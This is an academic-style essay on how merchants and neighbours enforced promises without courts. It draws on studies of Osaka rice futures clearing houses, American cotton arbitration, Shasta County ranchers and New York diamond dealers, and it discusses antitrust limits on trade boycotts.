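The Osaka traders punished people who defaulted, and they also reduced the temptation to default. Each trader dealt through a clearing house, a firm that recorded his trades and settled them. The shogunate licensed 50 of these firms in 1731 and ten more in 1746, and they could carry out clients' orders but not trade for themselves. Traders handed in their notebooks every evening. In an example from Moss and Kintgen, a man who had bought a contract at 95 silver coins and sold it at 99 had 4 coins credited to his account, so he didn't have to collect 99 from one person and pay 95 to another.

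Clerks from the Osaka clearing houses generally met every three days to compare open positions with the market price. A trader whose position had lost value had to deposit money to cover the loss. In London, a broker who settled once a quarter could run up three months of losses before anyone asked him to pay.

Traders also left a deposit of up to a third of a contract's value. Suppose a man buys 100 koku at 60 monme of silver each, for 6,000 monme, and deposits 2,000. If the price falls to 50, he pays the 1,000 he has lost, because defaulting would lose him the 2,000 deposit. Defaulting saves him money only if the price falls below 40 before the clearing house asks for a larger deposit. But Schaede cites an entry for 1770 that implies a minimum deposit of about 5 per cent, or 300 monme in this example, which would cover a fall of only 3 monme per koku.

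Schaede also says that the clearing houses guaranteed the contracts, so a trader didn't need to know whether the other side could pay. Moss and Kintgen report that scholars disagree about the guarantee. It would have given the clearing houses a strong reason to watch their clients, since the clearing houses would have had to pay for any default. Only four of the original sixty survived into the nineteenth century, and Schaede suspects that daily clearing lost them money.

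Reputation also discouraged default, because traders exchanged news of defaults at the market and a man who failed to repay a loan could find that nobody would trade with him. The exchange's directors settled disputes and supervised trading. Every member benefited from this enforcement, but few wanted to be directors, who could not trade for themselves during their year in office. Some reported sick, and others traded openly to get themselves suspended from the board.

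Merchants also used boycotts against the much more powerful lords. The shogunate announced in 1685 that it would no longer hear cases about purchases on credit, and in 1712 and 1719 it refused most or all cases about samurai debts. Okazaki's *The Role of the Merchant Coalition in Premodern Japanese Economic Development* takes such refusals as a sign that public contract enforcement was working badly. The merchants who managed the lords' finances could blacklist a lord who had wronged one of them and jointly refuse him credit until he made amends.

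This worked on a lord who would need another loan, but it offered no protection against the shogunate. In 1705 the shogunate confiscated the property of Yodoya, a merchant who had hosted the rice market at his house, and cancelled the enormous debts that lords owed him.

### Twelve years with courts

According to West, the shogunate let traders enforce futures contracts in court from 1773 until 1784. He compared the market before, during and after this period. If the traders had needed courts, the market should have improved after 1773 and worsened after 1784.

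One of West's measures was the correlation between the futures price and the spot price, which is the price for immediate sale. The two prices should move together if the futures market works well, because both respond to the same news about harvests and demand. According to Yadlin's *A public choice approach to private ordering*, West's price data ran from 1755 to 1827 and the correlations were high throughout. When courts enforced the contracts, the correlation was slightly lower than before and slightly higher than afterwards. West concluded that enforceability had not dramatically changed how well the market worked, though he admitted that some of his evidence was sketchy.

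The correlation fell slightly both when the courts opened and when they closed, which looks more like a slow decline than an effect of the courts. The courts may have slowed a decline already under way, but 12 years, or 36 trading periods, is too little data to tell from such small differences.

Correlation is also a poor guide to how well traders kept their promises. If fear of default had made futures trade a tenth below the spot price every day, the two prices would still have moved together perfectly. Correlation doesn't measure defaults or how many people stayed away because they didn't trust the market. Yadlin objects that West's figures show at most a very weak form of efficiency, in which prices reflect the information in past prices.

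*An Empirical Analysis of the Efficiency of the Osaka Rice Market* (Hamori, Hamori and Anderson, 2001) used a different statistical method and reached a compatible result. It found that the futures market was efficient between 1763 and 1780 and less so between 1851 and 1864. The first period combines ten years without courts and eight with them, so it can't show whether the market was more efficient with courts or without them. The second begins 67 years after the courts closed, and many other things could have weakened the market by then.

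Other changes happened around 1773. Schaede's evidence of low deposits dates from 1770, and in 1774 the exchange stopped electing its directors and let them nominate their successors. If lower deposits made default more tempting while courts made it less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

There is also some doubt about what the government did in 1773. Schaede describes the introduction of "suing-days", when merchants could bring cases of fraud or default in rice bills before the governor of Osaka. If a claim was justified, the government paid it. This went further than ordinary enforcement because it put public money behind the debt, but it concerned bills issued by warehouses. If the reform did little for futures contracts, we would expect only a small change in the futures market, and that change would be weak evidence about whether courts matter.

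If West is right about the reform, the most natural explanation is that clearing houses, deposits and the fear of exclusion already prevented most defaults, so courts could add little. This would match the earlier village example, where everyone was already honest and a court only cost money. A market without clearing houses might not do as well.

Yadlin argues instead that the market did better in the court years, and that the shogunate kept traders out of court at other times to protect its own monopoly power and that of a small group of traders. The motive is plausible, because traders who can sue depend less on an insider's reputation. But the correlations were slightly higher before 1773 than in the court years, so they don't support his claim about performance.

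His other objection is that Dojima was hardly private. The shogunate had sold licences to 500 rice traders and 800 brokers, and its 1730 decree allowed futures trading only at Dojima. A London lame duck could go on working outside Jonathan's, but a trader shut out of Dojima had no other lawful futures market. The government therefore made exclusion a harsher penalty even while it refused to enforce contracts. When it opened the courts in 1773, it gave the traders a second kind of support.

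## American cotton and grain associations since the nineteenth century

Unlike Osaka's futures traders, who had access to courts for twelve years, American cotton traders always had access to them. They still began to write their own rules and set up private tribunals in the mid-nineteenth century, and they kept both. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) studied the system as it stood in the 1990s, using interviews, surveys and the trade's own records.

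The main users of the cotton trade's private legal system were merchants, who sold cotton, and mills, which spun it. Their national associations jointly adopted the Southern Mill Rules, which in 1984 covered 75 to 80 per cent of the cotton that American mills bought. Traders agreed deals worth millions of dollars in short telephone calls and often confirmed them in writing only days later. Grading cotton was also partly a matter of opinion, so buyers cared a good deal about a seller's reputation. The associations ruled on who had broken a contract, which gave those reputations a firmer basis than gossip.

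### From complaint to expulsion

Suppose a merchant agrees to sell a mill 100,000 pounds of cotton at 70 cents a pound. Before delivery the price rises to 80 cents, and he sells the cotton to someone else. Under the Southern Mill Rules, the mill could claim the $10,000 difference in price plus a penalty of half a cent a pound, or $500. It had to obtain three offers for the same cotton and base its claim on the lowest. It then had three business days to send the merchant a bill, and he had five to pay.

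If he refused, the mill could go to the Board of Appeals, whose two arbitrators came from the merchants' and the mills' associations. Each side paid a $400 fee, which the winner got back. Each side sent in its arguments and documents, such as letters and telephone logs, with the names blacked out. The board held no hearings, and the evidence closed within 30 days of filing. If the arbitrators disagreed, they could appoint a third, but they never needed one in 28 cases between 1975 and 1996.

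Merchants could take disputes with each other to the Memphis Cotton Exchange, founded in 1873. Seven arbitrators heard witnesses, and between 1978 and 1991 cases took an average of 39 days and at most 84. By contrast, according to Bernstein, if a court writes an opinion at all, it does so five or six years after the dispute arises.

The Board of Appeals sent its written rulings to every member of both associations. It left out the parties' names, but in important cases traders soon learned them through gossip. In its rulings, the Board often criticised how one or both sides had behaved, so a trader could win on a technicality and still damage his reputation.

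If the merchant in the example did not pay the $10,500, his regional association could expel him and publicise the fact. The national association would then tell its own members and the other regional associations. Three of the four regional associations could also expel a member for defying another association's ruling. Of 13 mills that Bernstein surveyed, 12 would deal with a merchant who belonged to no association. But six would not deal with a merchant whom an association had expelled, and three more said they were unlikely to.

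The Memphis exchange could also auction a defaulter's membership to pay the winner. A membership was once worth about $20,000, enough to cover the award in the example, but by 1997 it was worth only about $2,500.

The mills' association did not expel members who ignored a ruling, but there were few mills, and merchants and banks quickly heard when one refused to pay. That mill then had to pay more for its cotton or pay before delivery, if it could buy any at all.

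Bernstein reports that merchants paid promptly unless they were bankrupt or close to it. A bankrupt merchant lost his membership, and to regain it he in practice had to repay his debts to other members in full, including those the bankruptcy court had cancelled.

Her evidence on compliance comes mainly from interviews, not from a count of paid awards, and most of the people she interviewed ran the associations or traded within them. The Board of Appeals and the Memphis exchange each decided only about two cases a year. As in Wisconsin, the low number of cases is consistent with her account but does not prove it.

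### Strict rulings and flexible dealing

The arbitrators applied precise rules and considered little else. A buyer who wanted to complain about quality had ten business days from delivery rather than a "reasonable" time. The Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in American courts, instead requires good faith and has judges interpret a contract in light of trade custom and the parties' past conduct. Of 91 opinions that the Memphis exchange issued between 1944 and 1991, only three mentioned custom. In a 1987 case the Board of Appeals thought its ruling so unjust that it recommended, but did not order, that the seller make the buyer an allowance.

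Outside the tribunals, the same traders routinely relaxed the rules. They accepted late deliveries and late payments, and merchants charged inflexible mills more. In Bernstein's example, a truck reaches a mill an hour after closing time on a Friday. If the loading manager is still there and agrees to unload it, the merchant need not pay the driver to wait all weekend. Under the Code, a series of such favours might become evidence that the contract required them, so a cautious mill would tell its staff to refuse. The cotton tribunals disregarded such favours, so traders could grant them without that risk.

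Bernstein had already made this argument in a 1996 study of the grain and feed trade, where arbitrators also decided cases strictly. She argued that traders follow different norms at different stages, making allowances while they expect to keep dealing with each other and insisting on the written terms once the relationship has ended. A judge who treats past favours as part of the contract therefore applies the norms of a friendly relationship to people who have fallen out. One mill told her that it had informal understandings with most merchants but would insist on the Southern Mill Rules as soon as a merchant showed bad intentions.

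The cases that reached the Board of Appeals fit this account. Between 1975 and 1996, 54 per cent clearly involved traders who did not intend to deal with each other again, and another 18 per cent arguably involved such traders. Usually one side had run out of money, closed an office, changed owners or lost the person who handled the deal. Macaulay had noticed something similar in Wisconsin, where the dealers who sued were often those whose franchises a manufacturer had cancelled.

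Merchants could become warier of a mill that insisted too early on its rights under a written contract. One year in the early 1990s, bad weather left little cotton of a type that many merchants had promised to deliver. Most mills accepted a different type at a different price. Some would not or could not, and merchants afterwards sold to them only on short contracts.

Precise rules also made rulings easier to predict, which helped traders to settle, and made biased rulings easier to spot. They let a trader claim damages without revealing his profits, customers or suppliers, but this meant he could not recover all his losses. In a case decided in 1996, a buyer claimed $158,500 for further losses caused by a breach and received none of it.

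Bernstein argues that this suited traders, who did not want to open their books to people they would bargain with again, and that the fear of a bad reputation made up for the low damages. Her evidence also suggests that damages may have stayed low partly because mills and merchants could not agree to raise them. Rising cotton prices had made the half-cent penalty trivial, but it proved very hard to increase because mills would have gained more from an increase than merchants would.

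Reputation mattered less in grain than in cotton, because grain has objective grades and a buyer depends less on the seller's word. By the 1990s machines could also grade cotton, but they were too expensive to use on every bale. Bernstein thought cheaper machines might lead cotton traders to rely more on formal contracts.

### What the courts added

The winner of an arbitration could ask a court to enter the award as a judgment and then use the state's power to seize assets, but he rarely needed to. Before 1920, arbitration awards were not legally enforceable, so the associations could rely only on expulsion and reputation. These evidently worked, although a trader could presumably still sue over the original contract, and Bernstein gives no figures on how many losing traders paid in those years.

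The tribunals reduced the temptation to default after a large price movement, which London's stockbrokers had also faced. In the cotton example, the award takes back the $10,000 that the merchant gained from the price rise. Bernstein doubts that reputation alone could have kept traders honest when prices moved so much. But the award deters the merchant only if he expects to pay it. By the logic of Milgrom and colleagues' model, he will pay without a court forcing him to only if expulsion would cost him more than $10,500. After a big enough price rise, the tribunal would need a court to enforce its award.

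Bankruptcy made courts more important. Most members of the Southern Cotton Association traded on a handshake until 1987. An executive of the association told Bernstein that members had switched to written contracts because more mills were going bankrupt and merchants needed documents to protect their claims. She did not think members had come to trust each other less.

Cotton does not fit neatly into Richman's distinction between promises enforced by the state and those enforced only by boycott. The threat of expulsion was usually enough to make merchants keep their promises if they wanted to stay in business. Courts mattered more when a debtor had no future trade to lose.

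### When a boycott serves a cartel

If the merchants agreed to charge mills at least 85 cents a pound and one of them sold at 80, the others could expel him and circulate his name, just as they would if he had broken a contract. They would then be running a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to keep prices up.

Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, argues that American antitrust law could prohibit useful boycotts along with harmful ones. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has held many boycotts by competitors illegal "per se", meaning regardless of whether they did any good. In 1914 it ruled against lumber retailers who had circulated a list of wholesalers that also sold directly to the public. An association that circulates the names of defaulters does something similar.

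Richman considers a 1941 case the closest precedent. A fashion manufacturers' guild had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs, and the Supreme Court held that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying had been a legal wrong in every state. By the same reasoning, traders could not justify a boycott by showing that its target had broken contracts.

Even if traders say they each decided independently not to deal with an expelled merchant, courts can infer an agreement if refusing him made business sense only because the others refused too. This rule is awkward for community enforcement because a court could treat a bystander's decision to give up a profitable deal to punish a cheat as evidence of a conspiracy. A mill that avoids the merchant because he might not deliver is safer, since it has its own reason to refuse. Courts have let competitors share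 customers' credit histories when each then decided for itself whether to give credit.

Richman wants judges to drop the per se rule for such boycotts and apply the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms. He also wants them to accept "court failure" as a justification. A judge applying his test would ask whether public courts can give traders the security they need. If they cannot, she would compare the boycott with other remedies, such as a single firm that employs and supervises people who now trade with one another. She would also consider whether the group was using its power to keep out efficient newcomers or to enrich its leaders.

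A boycott of a buyer who disappeared with the goods could pass this test, but the expulsion of the merchant who sold at 80 cents should fail, because he cheated no customer. Richman suggests that New York's diamond dealers may have failed the test when they expelled a member for publishing market prices.

Cotton is a harder case for his test than diamonds. A thief can carry diamonds abroad in a pocket, but a court can usually find a cotton merchant's warehouse and bank account. Cotton traders would have to argue that their tribunals were so much cheaper and faster than courts that the saving justified the exclusion.

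The associations could also argue that they had kept few competitors out. Bernstein found that they had long tried to recruit members, and that membership gave newcomers a reputation that would otherwise have taken years to earn. The Memphis exchange limited itself to 132 members but had only 90 member firms when she studied it. She still thought antitrust law might be needed to keep the associations from misusing their power. The social ties that helped the associations enforce promises could also exclude people who had never broken one. The Augusta Cotton Exchange, where men gambled and played checkers as well as traded, did not allow women in until the 1920s.

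One objection to Richman's test is that a cartel can always accuse its victim of breaking a promise, and a judge would have to work out the real reason for the expulsion. Richman concedes that this may be difficult. A flat ban on boycotts avoids this problem but also prohibits some useful boycotts.

According to Bernstein, antitrust law stopped the cotton associations from punishing members who dealt with an expelled trader. They could only announce the expulsion and let each member decide whether to keep dealing with the trader, yet one mill described expulsion as usually "a death blow" to a merchant's business. She sees advantages in this restriction, because members who think a ruling unfair can ignore the expulsion, which limits the arbitrators' power, and a trader who hopes to return has less reason to gamble recklessly. If announcing an expulsion is enough, the law has little need to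 permit an agreed boycott.

Publicity may not be enough everywhere. Congress exempted export associations from the antitrust laws in 1918, and cotton exporters used the exemption to keep a public list of parties that had defaulted on export contracts. A firm could get off the list only by paying its whole debt. By informal custom, a creditor who settled for less risked being blacklisted himself, though exporters did not always enforce this. The exporters went beyond publicity in the part of the trade where court judgments were hardest to obtain and enforce, and where Richman's argument from court failure is strongest.

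## Cattle ranchers in Shasta County in the 1980s

A farmer whose neighbour's cattle keep eating his crops can't change neighbours unless one of them moves, whereas a cotton merchant who fell out with one mill could sell to another. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase used the example of a farmer and a rancher to argue that, if bargaining cost nothing, the law on straying cattle would not affect how many cattle the rancher kept or what fences they built.

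Suppose the cattle would eat crops worth $100 a year and a fence would cost $60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he builds the fence and saves $40. If it doesn't, the farmer pays him something between $60 and $100 a year to build it. The fence goes up either way, and the law only affects who pays for it. If the fence cost $150 a year, nobody would build it under either rule.

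Neighbours who bargain like this start from their legal rights, so they have to know them. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) investigated whether real neighbours bargained this way in Shasta County, a ranching area in northern California. Since 1945 the county's elected supervisors had been able to "close the range" in parts of the county. In closed range, a cattle owner had to pay for damage his animals did on other people's land, even if he had been careful. In open range, which covered most of the county, he generally owed nothing if his cattle strayed onto unfenced land, even if he had been careless.

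In 1973 the supervisors closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. In 1982 they rejected a petition to close another 96 around nearby Oak Run. Ellickson concentrated on the southern border of the closed area, where he could compare neighbours who lived under different rules. He conducted 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: 11 ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small plots that had attracted retirees and migrants from the cities. The rest were with people such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not choose the landowners at random, and he thought cooperative people were probably overrepresented, but he checked their accounts against court records.

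### The owner is responsible

Twenty-one of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked knew which kind of range they lived in. They also knew that in closed range a cattle owner had to pay even if he had been careful, whereas legal specialists generally thought he had to pay only if he had been careless. But the landowners wrongly believed that a cattle owner in open range never had to pay. He did if his animals broke through a sound fence enclosing the victim's land, or if he deliberately drove them onto it. Frank Ellis (a pseudonym, like most names in the study) ran the largest ranching business in the area, and his men herded cattle across other people's land and grazed them there. None of the people Ellickson interviewed realised that this was illegal.

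In practice, neighbours settled their disputes without regard to either rule. Almost everyone agreed that an owner was responsible for what his animals did, in both open and closed range. One rancher compared free grazing on a neighbour's land to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that the neighbour's wife had cooked. Another, whose cattle had destroyed less than $100 worth of corn, had to work hard to persuade the victim to accept payment. He said he would have felt just as responsible under the other rule.

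When an animal strayed onto a neighbour's land, people expected the neighbour to put up with minor damage. He telephoned the owner, who apologised, thanked him and fetched the animal. A rancher who found a stray in his herd often kept it until he next gathered his cattle, sometimes months later, and did not charge the owner for its feed, which was worth perhaps $10 to $100.

Ellickson concluded that Coase's example gave the right result for the wrong reason. The legal rule made no difference to the fences between ranches and farms because neighbours ignored it, not because they bargained their way to the same result. They ignored it because learning and enforcing it was more trouble than the grass was worth.

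The law did, however, affect where cattle grazed. "Traditionalist" ranchers let their animals roam unfenced mountain forests in summer. They believed that in open range "the motorist buys the cow", and that closing the range would make them liable when a car hit a cow. An anonymous review of Ellickson's later book on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains that the type of range had little or no effect on who paid for a collision, yet traditionalists gave up their grazing leases in an area after a closure. One farmer near Round Mountain had cattle in his alfalfa almost every week in 1973. By the early 1980s, after many of the mountain ranchers had declined to renew their leases, cattle came only a couple of times a year. The closure seems to have changed the ranchers' behaviour because they misunderstood its legal effect.

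### Keeping accounts

If neighbours' animals stray about equally often, the damage each neighbour puts up with evens out. When one neighbour's animals strayed more, Ellickson found that people kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. The account covered everything they did together, including water supply, fence repairs, controlled burning of brush and the volunteer fire department. A farmer who had lost grass to a rancher's cattle might think they were even if the rancher had looked after his place while he was away. Ranchers preferred to settle these debts in kind, because paying money suggested that the two were not on neighbourly terms.

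Some people liked to be owed a favour. Ellis's cattle once ate six or seven tons of hay belonging to Larry Brennan, who put his loss at $300 to $500. Ellis told him to come and take some hay from his barn. Brennan declined, partly because he thought he should not have stacked the hay on unfenced land, and partly because he expected to have more influence over Ellis if Ellis was in his debt. Ellis left the county in 1982 and moved 100 miles away, which made the favour hard to collect.

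### From gossip to lawyers

If an owner kept letting his animals stray, his neighbours could respond more forcefully. The table lists their responses roughly in Ellickson's order, from mildest to most serious.

| Response | What Ellickson found |
|---|---|
| Gossip | One resident spread word that a rancher had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology |
| Driving the animals somewhere inconvenient | Two people admitted doing this |
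| Threatening or harming an animal | Six landowners had threatened to kill one, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle |
| Complaining to a county official | Ranchette owners did this, but established ranchers rarely did |
| Asking for money | Two leading insurers received fewer than ten claims a year from the county |
| Hiring a lawyer | He found two cases of straying cattle in the area he studied |

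If someone's cattle kept trespassing, neighbours thought it more acceptable to shoot one of the animals than to sue the owner, although shooting it was a crime. The authorities sometimes tolerated such retaliation. When one rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept getting onto his land, the official replied that he "would have deaf ears".

None of this worked on Ellis. Ranchette owners saw that he did not care what they thought of him, so they reported him to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other large ranchers thought, but he did not. He built three miles of fence along a road only after the local supervisor, John Caton, threatened to support closing the range. His herds finally disappeared because beef prices fell and his banks seized the cattle. Before he left, he had his men tear down the fence.

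### What makes a group close-knit

In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson generalised these findings into the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximise their total welfare from everyday dealings with one another. He defined a group as close-knit if informal power is spread widely among its members and the information they need to control one another circulates easily. Such a group can be large. Welfare includes leisure and social status as well as money. The hypothesis takes basic rules against theft and violence as given and does not cover charity.

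According to Astral Codex Ten, Ellickson argued that the Shasta norm makes sense because a rancher can prevent damage more cheaply than his neighbours can. Holding him responsible whether or not he was careless also saves them from investigating each incident. Ellickson predicted a different norm for the mid-nineteenth century, when cattle were everywhere and crops were rare. In the 1850s, before barbed wire, a mile of fence cost about as much as an average family earned in a year. Fencing the occasional farmer's field would have been cheaper than fencing in the ranchers' herds.

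California's 1850 statute entitled a farmer to damages only if he had fenced his land, but Ellickson's study gives reason not to assume that neighbours followed the law.

The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can measure the welfare that other norms would have produced. Ellickson relied on informal comparisons. The reviewer points out that the reasoning easily becomes circular if a researcher infers what people value from their norms and then finds that the norms serve those values.

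Ellickson's study of whalers gives a better test, because their rules varied to suit the species they hunted. Right whales swim weakly and seldom escaped once harpooned, so a crew owned one only while it was attached to their boat. Sperm whales often broke free, so the first crew to harpoon one kept their claim as long as they stayed in pursuit. However, the anthropologist Yngvesson notes in *Beastly Neighbors* that the fullest evidence for these customs comes from court records, and she suspects that legal disputes helped create the customs.

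### Lawsuits, strangers and newcomers

Both cases that reached lawyers involved people other residents regarded as "odd ducks" or "bad apples". In one, a cattle owner claimed that his animals had strayed onto a neighbor's land by accident, but the landowner found a salt block there, which suggested otherwise. In the other, the ranchette owner Doug Heinz seized three of Ellis's animals that had broken through his fence. He fed them for three months and sued for $750. Ellis sued him in turn, accusing him of shooting two cows. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. Both victims had first tried to settle without a lawyer.

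Yngvesson doubts that neighbourliness explains why there were so few lawsuits. Courts often treat quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, and suing over a little grass may cost more than it brings in. This objection is serious, but she also mentions evidence that weakens it. Two traditionalist brothers repeatedly sued motorists in small claims court for killing their cattle. A yearling sold for about $375 in 1982, roughly the value of Brennan's hay. So at least some ranchers would sue a stranger over a sum that size, though ranchers virtually never sued a neighbour.

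Ignorance of the law cannot explain the difference either. Victims in closed range knew the law was on their side, but they showed the same restraint as victims in open range, who may have stayed out of court because they thought they had no case.

The ranchers' norm that "the motorist buys the cow" put the cost of collisions on people who had no say in it. Ellickson accepted that groups often cooperate at the expense of outsiders. But motorists could reject the norm and sue. According to Astral Codex Ten, ranchers either settled these cases or lost them, and one couple lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle in open range.

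Yngvesson also questions whether the residents were close-knit. Ranchers had known the county's officials for years, while most ranchette owners were newcomers with few allies, so power was not widely distributed. This inequality may have affected the norms, since people with many cattle gained most when victims put up with damage. In his 1986 article, Ellickson explained this restraint partly by saying that most residents expected to be on both sides of such incidents, since even ranchette owners had dogs, which could harass or kill livestock. But dogs did not cause losses like the seven tons of hay eaten by cattle. However, ranchers also accepted responsibility for damage in open range, where they thought they were not legally liable, and a norm designed only for their benefit would not have required that.

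The political scientist Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects that Ellickson counts only lawyers' rules and official institutions as law. Ranchers relied every day on property boundaries and grazing leases, which were legal arrangements too. Ellickson could accept this, since his hypothesis takes basic property rights for granted. But it narrows his claim, because neighbours who managed without trespass law still needed some agreement about whose grass it was.

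The hypothesis also doesn't explain where norms come from, which the reviewer on Astral Codex Ten considers the book's biggest weakness. If norms merely move towards greater welfare, a reader needs to know how fast they move, what changes them, and whether they can get worse along the way. Otherwise anyone could excuse a harmful norm by saying that the group had not finished adjusting.

### Neighbours and merchants

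Merchants can protect themselves from a cheat by refusing to deal with him. A boycott does little to stop trespass, because a rancher's cattle can wander into a farmer's corn whether or not the two men have any dealings. This helps to explain why neighbours threatened to harm the animals instead.

Neighbours also have the advantage of dealing with each other in many ways. Suppose a rancher saves 30 by neglecting a fence, and the discount factor is 0.9 as before. If the farmer can retaliate only by ending one form of cooperation worth 1 a year, the rancher loses 9 in present value and neglects the fence. If the farmer can end four such forms of cooperation, the rancher loses 36 and repairs it. This works only if the rancher has little to gain by cheating in the other dealings, but bilateral punishment can then be enough in cases where a merchant would need help from the rest of his group.

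Leaving is also hard for a family that has ranched the same land for generations, but it was easier for Heinz and Ellis. When the supervisors met in February 1982 to consider Heinz's petition to close the range, Heinz was about to move to a new house in the city of Redding, and Ellis's banks had begun to take his cattle. Ellickson notes that both men already knew they were leaving, so they had no future dealings to protect, like many of the cotton traders who went to arbitration.

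## Diamond dealers from the 1980s to the present

A diamond dealer can leave with other people's stones in his pocket, while a rancher who leaves the county has to sell his land and move his herd. Lee Benham, reviewing Richman's *Stateless Commerce* for the Independent Institute, notes that a pound of diamonds can be worth more than $30 million. Identifying a particular diamond is expensive, so a thief can easily sell stolen stones back into the trade.

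Dealers often hand over the stones and wait for the money, although insisting on cash would avoid much of this danger. Bernstein (1992) explains why in *Opting Out of the Legal System*. When she wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough (uncut) diamonds. It sold them in London ten times a year to between 150 and 200 chosen buyers, known as sightholders. De Beers offered each sightholder a box of stones at a fixed price and stopped inviting those who refused. Sightholders had seven days to pay, although a manufacturer needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell the stones.

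Banks readily lent to sightholders, because De Beers monitored them and their success seemed almost certain. Banks were warier of the smaller dealers who bought from sightholders, especially after diamond prices crashed in the early 1980s and dealers defaulted on their loans. Sellers therefore did much of the lending. A buyer took the stones and paid 30 or 60 days later, roughly the time it took to cut them. Sightholders could judge the risk more easily than a bank because they heard the trade's gossip and had dealt with the same people for years.

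### The New York club

Bernstein mainly studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, the largest American bourse, or diamond trading club. Its 2,000 members handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. An applicant needed two years' experience in the industry. The club displayed his photograph for ten days so that members could object, and the board could drop him for any reason during his first two years as a member. Joining cost $5,000, and membership cost $1,000 a year. The rules were more lenient for members' children and children-in-law.

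Members closed a deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing", which bound them without any document. They used written records where reputation gave little protection, such as when a broker carried an offer. The offer was written on a sealed envelope containing the stone, and the buyer signed across the seal. Otherwise, the broker could tell the seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat instead of $500 and keep the difference, and neither side would easily find out.

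Every member promised to take diamond disputes with other members to the club's private tribunal. Members brought about 150 cases a year and settled most in compulsory conciliation. Between 30 and 40 went to judgment. The arbitrators ruled within ten days of the hearing, gave no reasons and could award whatever sum they thought right. In one case, a dealer had accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made him apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. A separate committee handled cases where nobody disputed the facts. It could fine a member up to $1,000 or bar him from the trading hall for up to 20 days.

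The diamond club kept its rulings secret as long as the loser paid, whereas the cotton associations sent theirs to every member. If the loser had not paid after ten working days, the club put up his picture and details of the ruling, and informed the other bourses in the 20-member World Federation of Diamond Bourses. They displayed his picture too. Since a member of one bourse could trade at all of them, a dealer who defaulted in New York risked losing business all over the world. Like the judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model, the club publicised only unpaid awards, so a dealer who lost a case could protect his name by paying quickly.

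As in the cotton trade, a bankrupt member who wanted to return had to arrange to repay his debts in full. According to the trade publication IDEX Online, when a trader can't pay, the exchange calls him in with his creditors and tries to arrange a settlement, which often requires him to "bring money from home", for example by selling personal assets. He is liable even for debts he ran up through a limited company. If the talks fail, the exchange excludes him immediately.

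### What the courts still do

Bernstein gives several reasons why dealers avoided the courts. A case in New York could take up to three years, and a dealer with little spare cash might have to stop trading while he waited. A court would award him interest on the debt but usually considered the profit he could have made with the money too speculative to award. A lawsuit also made the dispute public.

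State courts nevertheless supported the club. They refused to hear disputes that members had agreed to arbitrate and, as in the cotton trade, would enforce an award if the winner asked. Winners rarely needed to ask, because a request would make the default public and, under the club's rules, add 15 per cent to the award for legal expenses. Judges also checked that the procedure was fair. In 1984 a New York court sent a case to an independent arbitrator after a letter in the club had accused the plaintiff of sympathising with the Palestine Liberation Organization.

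Dealers relied more on the law when outsiders were involved. Banks and insurers wanted ordinary written contracts. Some dealers also began to draw up formal documents when they gave stones to others to sell for them. Without these, if the person holding the stones went bankrupt, a court might let his creditors have them.

The law also restricted the club. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press but really, according to Bernstein, because he published a list of diamond prices. He sued, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the club, and the club eventually took him back. By the time Bernstein wrote, Rapaport was one of its arbitrators, and the club no longer expelled members until a court had confirmed the arbitration award against them. She argues that the club could not drive Rapaport out of the industry because he had not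 broken contracts. Dealers avoid a defaulter to protect themselves, but by avoiding Rapaport they would only have lost a useful source of prices.

### Families and religious communities

In *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, Richman describes Bernstein's view that dealers prefer private tribunals because they are faster and more expert than courts. He argues instead that dealers have no choice, because a debtor can take the stones abroad, where a court at home can't reach him. Something other than the courts therefore has to deter debtors from fleeing.

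Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, argues that family and religious ties led diamond dealers to keep their promises without courts, and that these ties gave Jewish merchants an advantage over competitors. A dealer about to retire stays honest so that his children can inherit a valuable business, as in Greif's account of the Maghribi traders.

A broker or cutter may have no such business to pass on. In New York, a disproportionate number of them were ultra-Orthodox Jews, who belong to close religious communities and value their place in them highly. A broker who stole a parcel of stones would lose that place as well as his job. Benham adds that a cheat harms his children's careers in the industry and their marriage prospects. According to Bernstein, the club's arbitrators sometimes turned to a rabbinical court, which could ban a member from the Jewish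 community for refusing to pay.

The club's penalties might not be enough to stop a broker from stealing. Suppose he earns $50,000 a year in commissions and is carrying stones worth $1 million. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing his income forever would cost him $450,000 in present value, so he would gain by disappearing even if he could sell the stones for only half their value. Richman asked a fairly poor man holding millions of dollars' worth of diamonds on New York's 47th Street why he didn't just take them and go, and by Benham's account the man replied, "Where would I go?"

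Richman also considers the historical explanation that guilds excluded Jews and rulers often expelled them, which made a trade in portable goods attractive. He accepts that this helps explain why Jewish merchants entered the diamond trade, but doesn't think it explains why they outperformed their rivals.

### Rules or community?

Bernstein's dealers insisted that they offered members and non-members the same terms and looked only at reputation. If the club's rules kept dealers honest, we would expect members to offer worse terms to non-members, whom the club could neither expel nor force into arbitration. Non-members also rarely sued each other. Bernstein concluded that fear for their reputations disciplined dealers more than the board of arbitrators did, so her account is closer to Richman's than he suggests.

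This evidence has limits. Bernstein relied on what dealers told her rather than comparing prices. Also, many non-members hoped to join the club, so members could punish them by objecting to their applications. There is some evidence that the rules themselves mattered, since dealers who left a new club in Los Angeles in the early 1980s gave its lack of arbitration as one reason.

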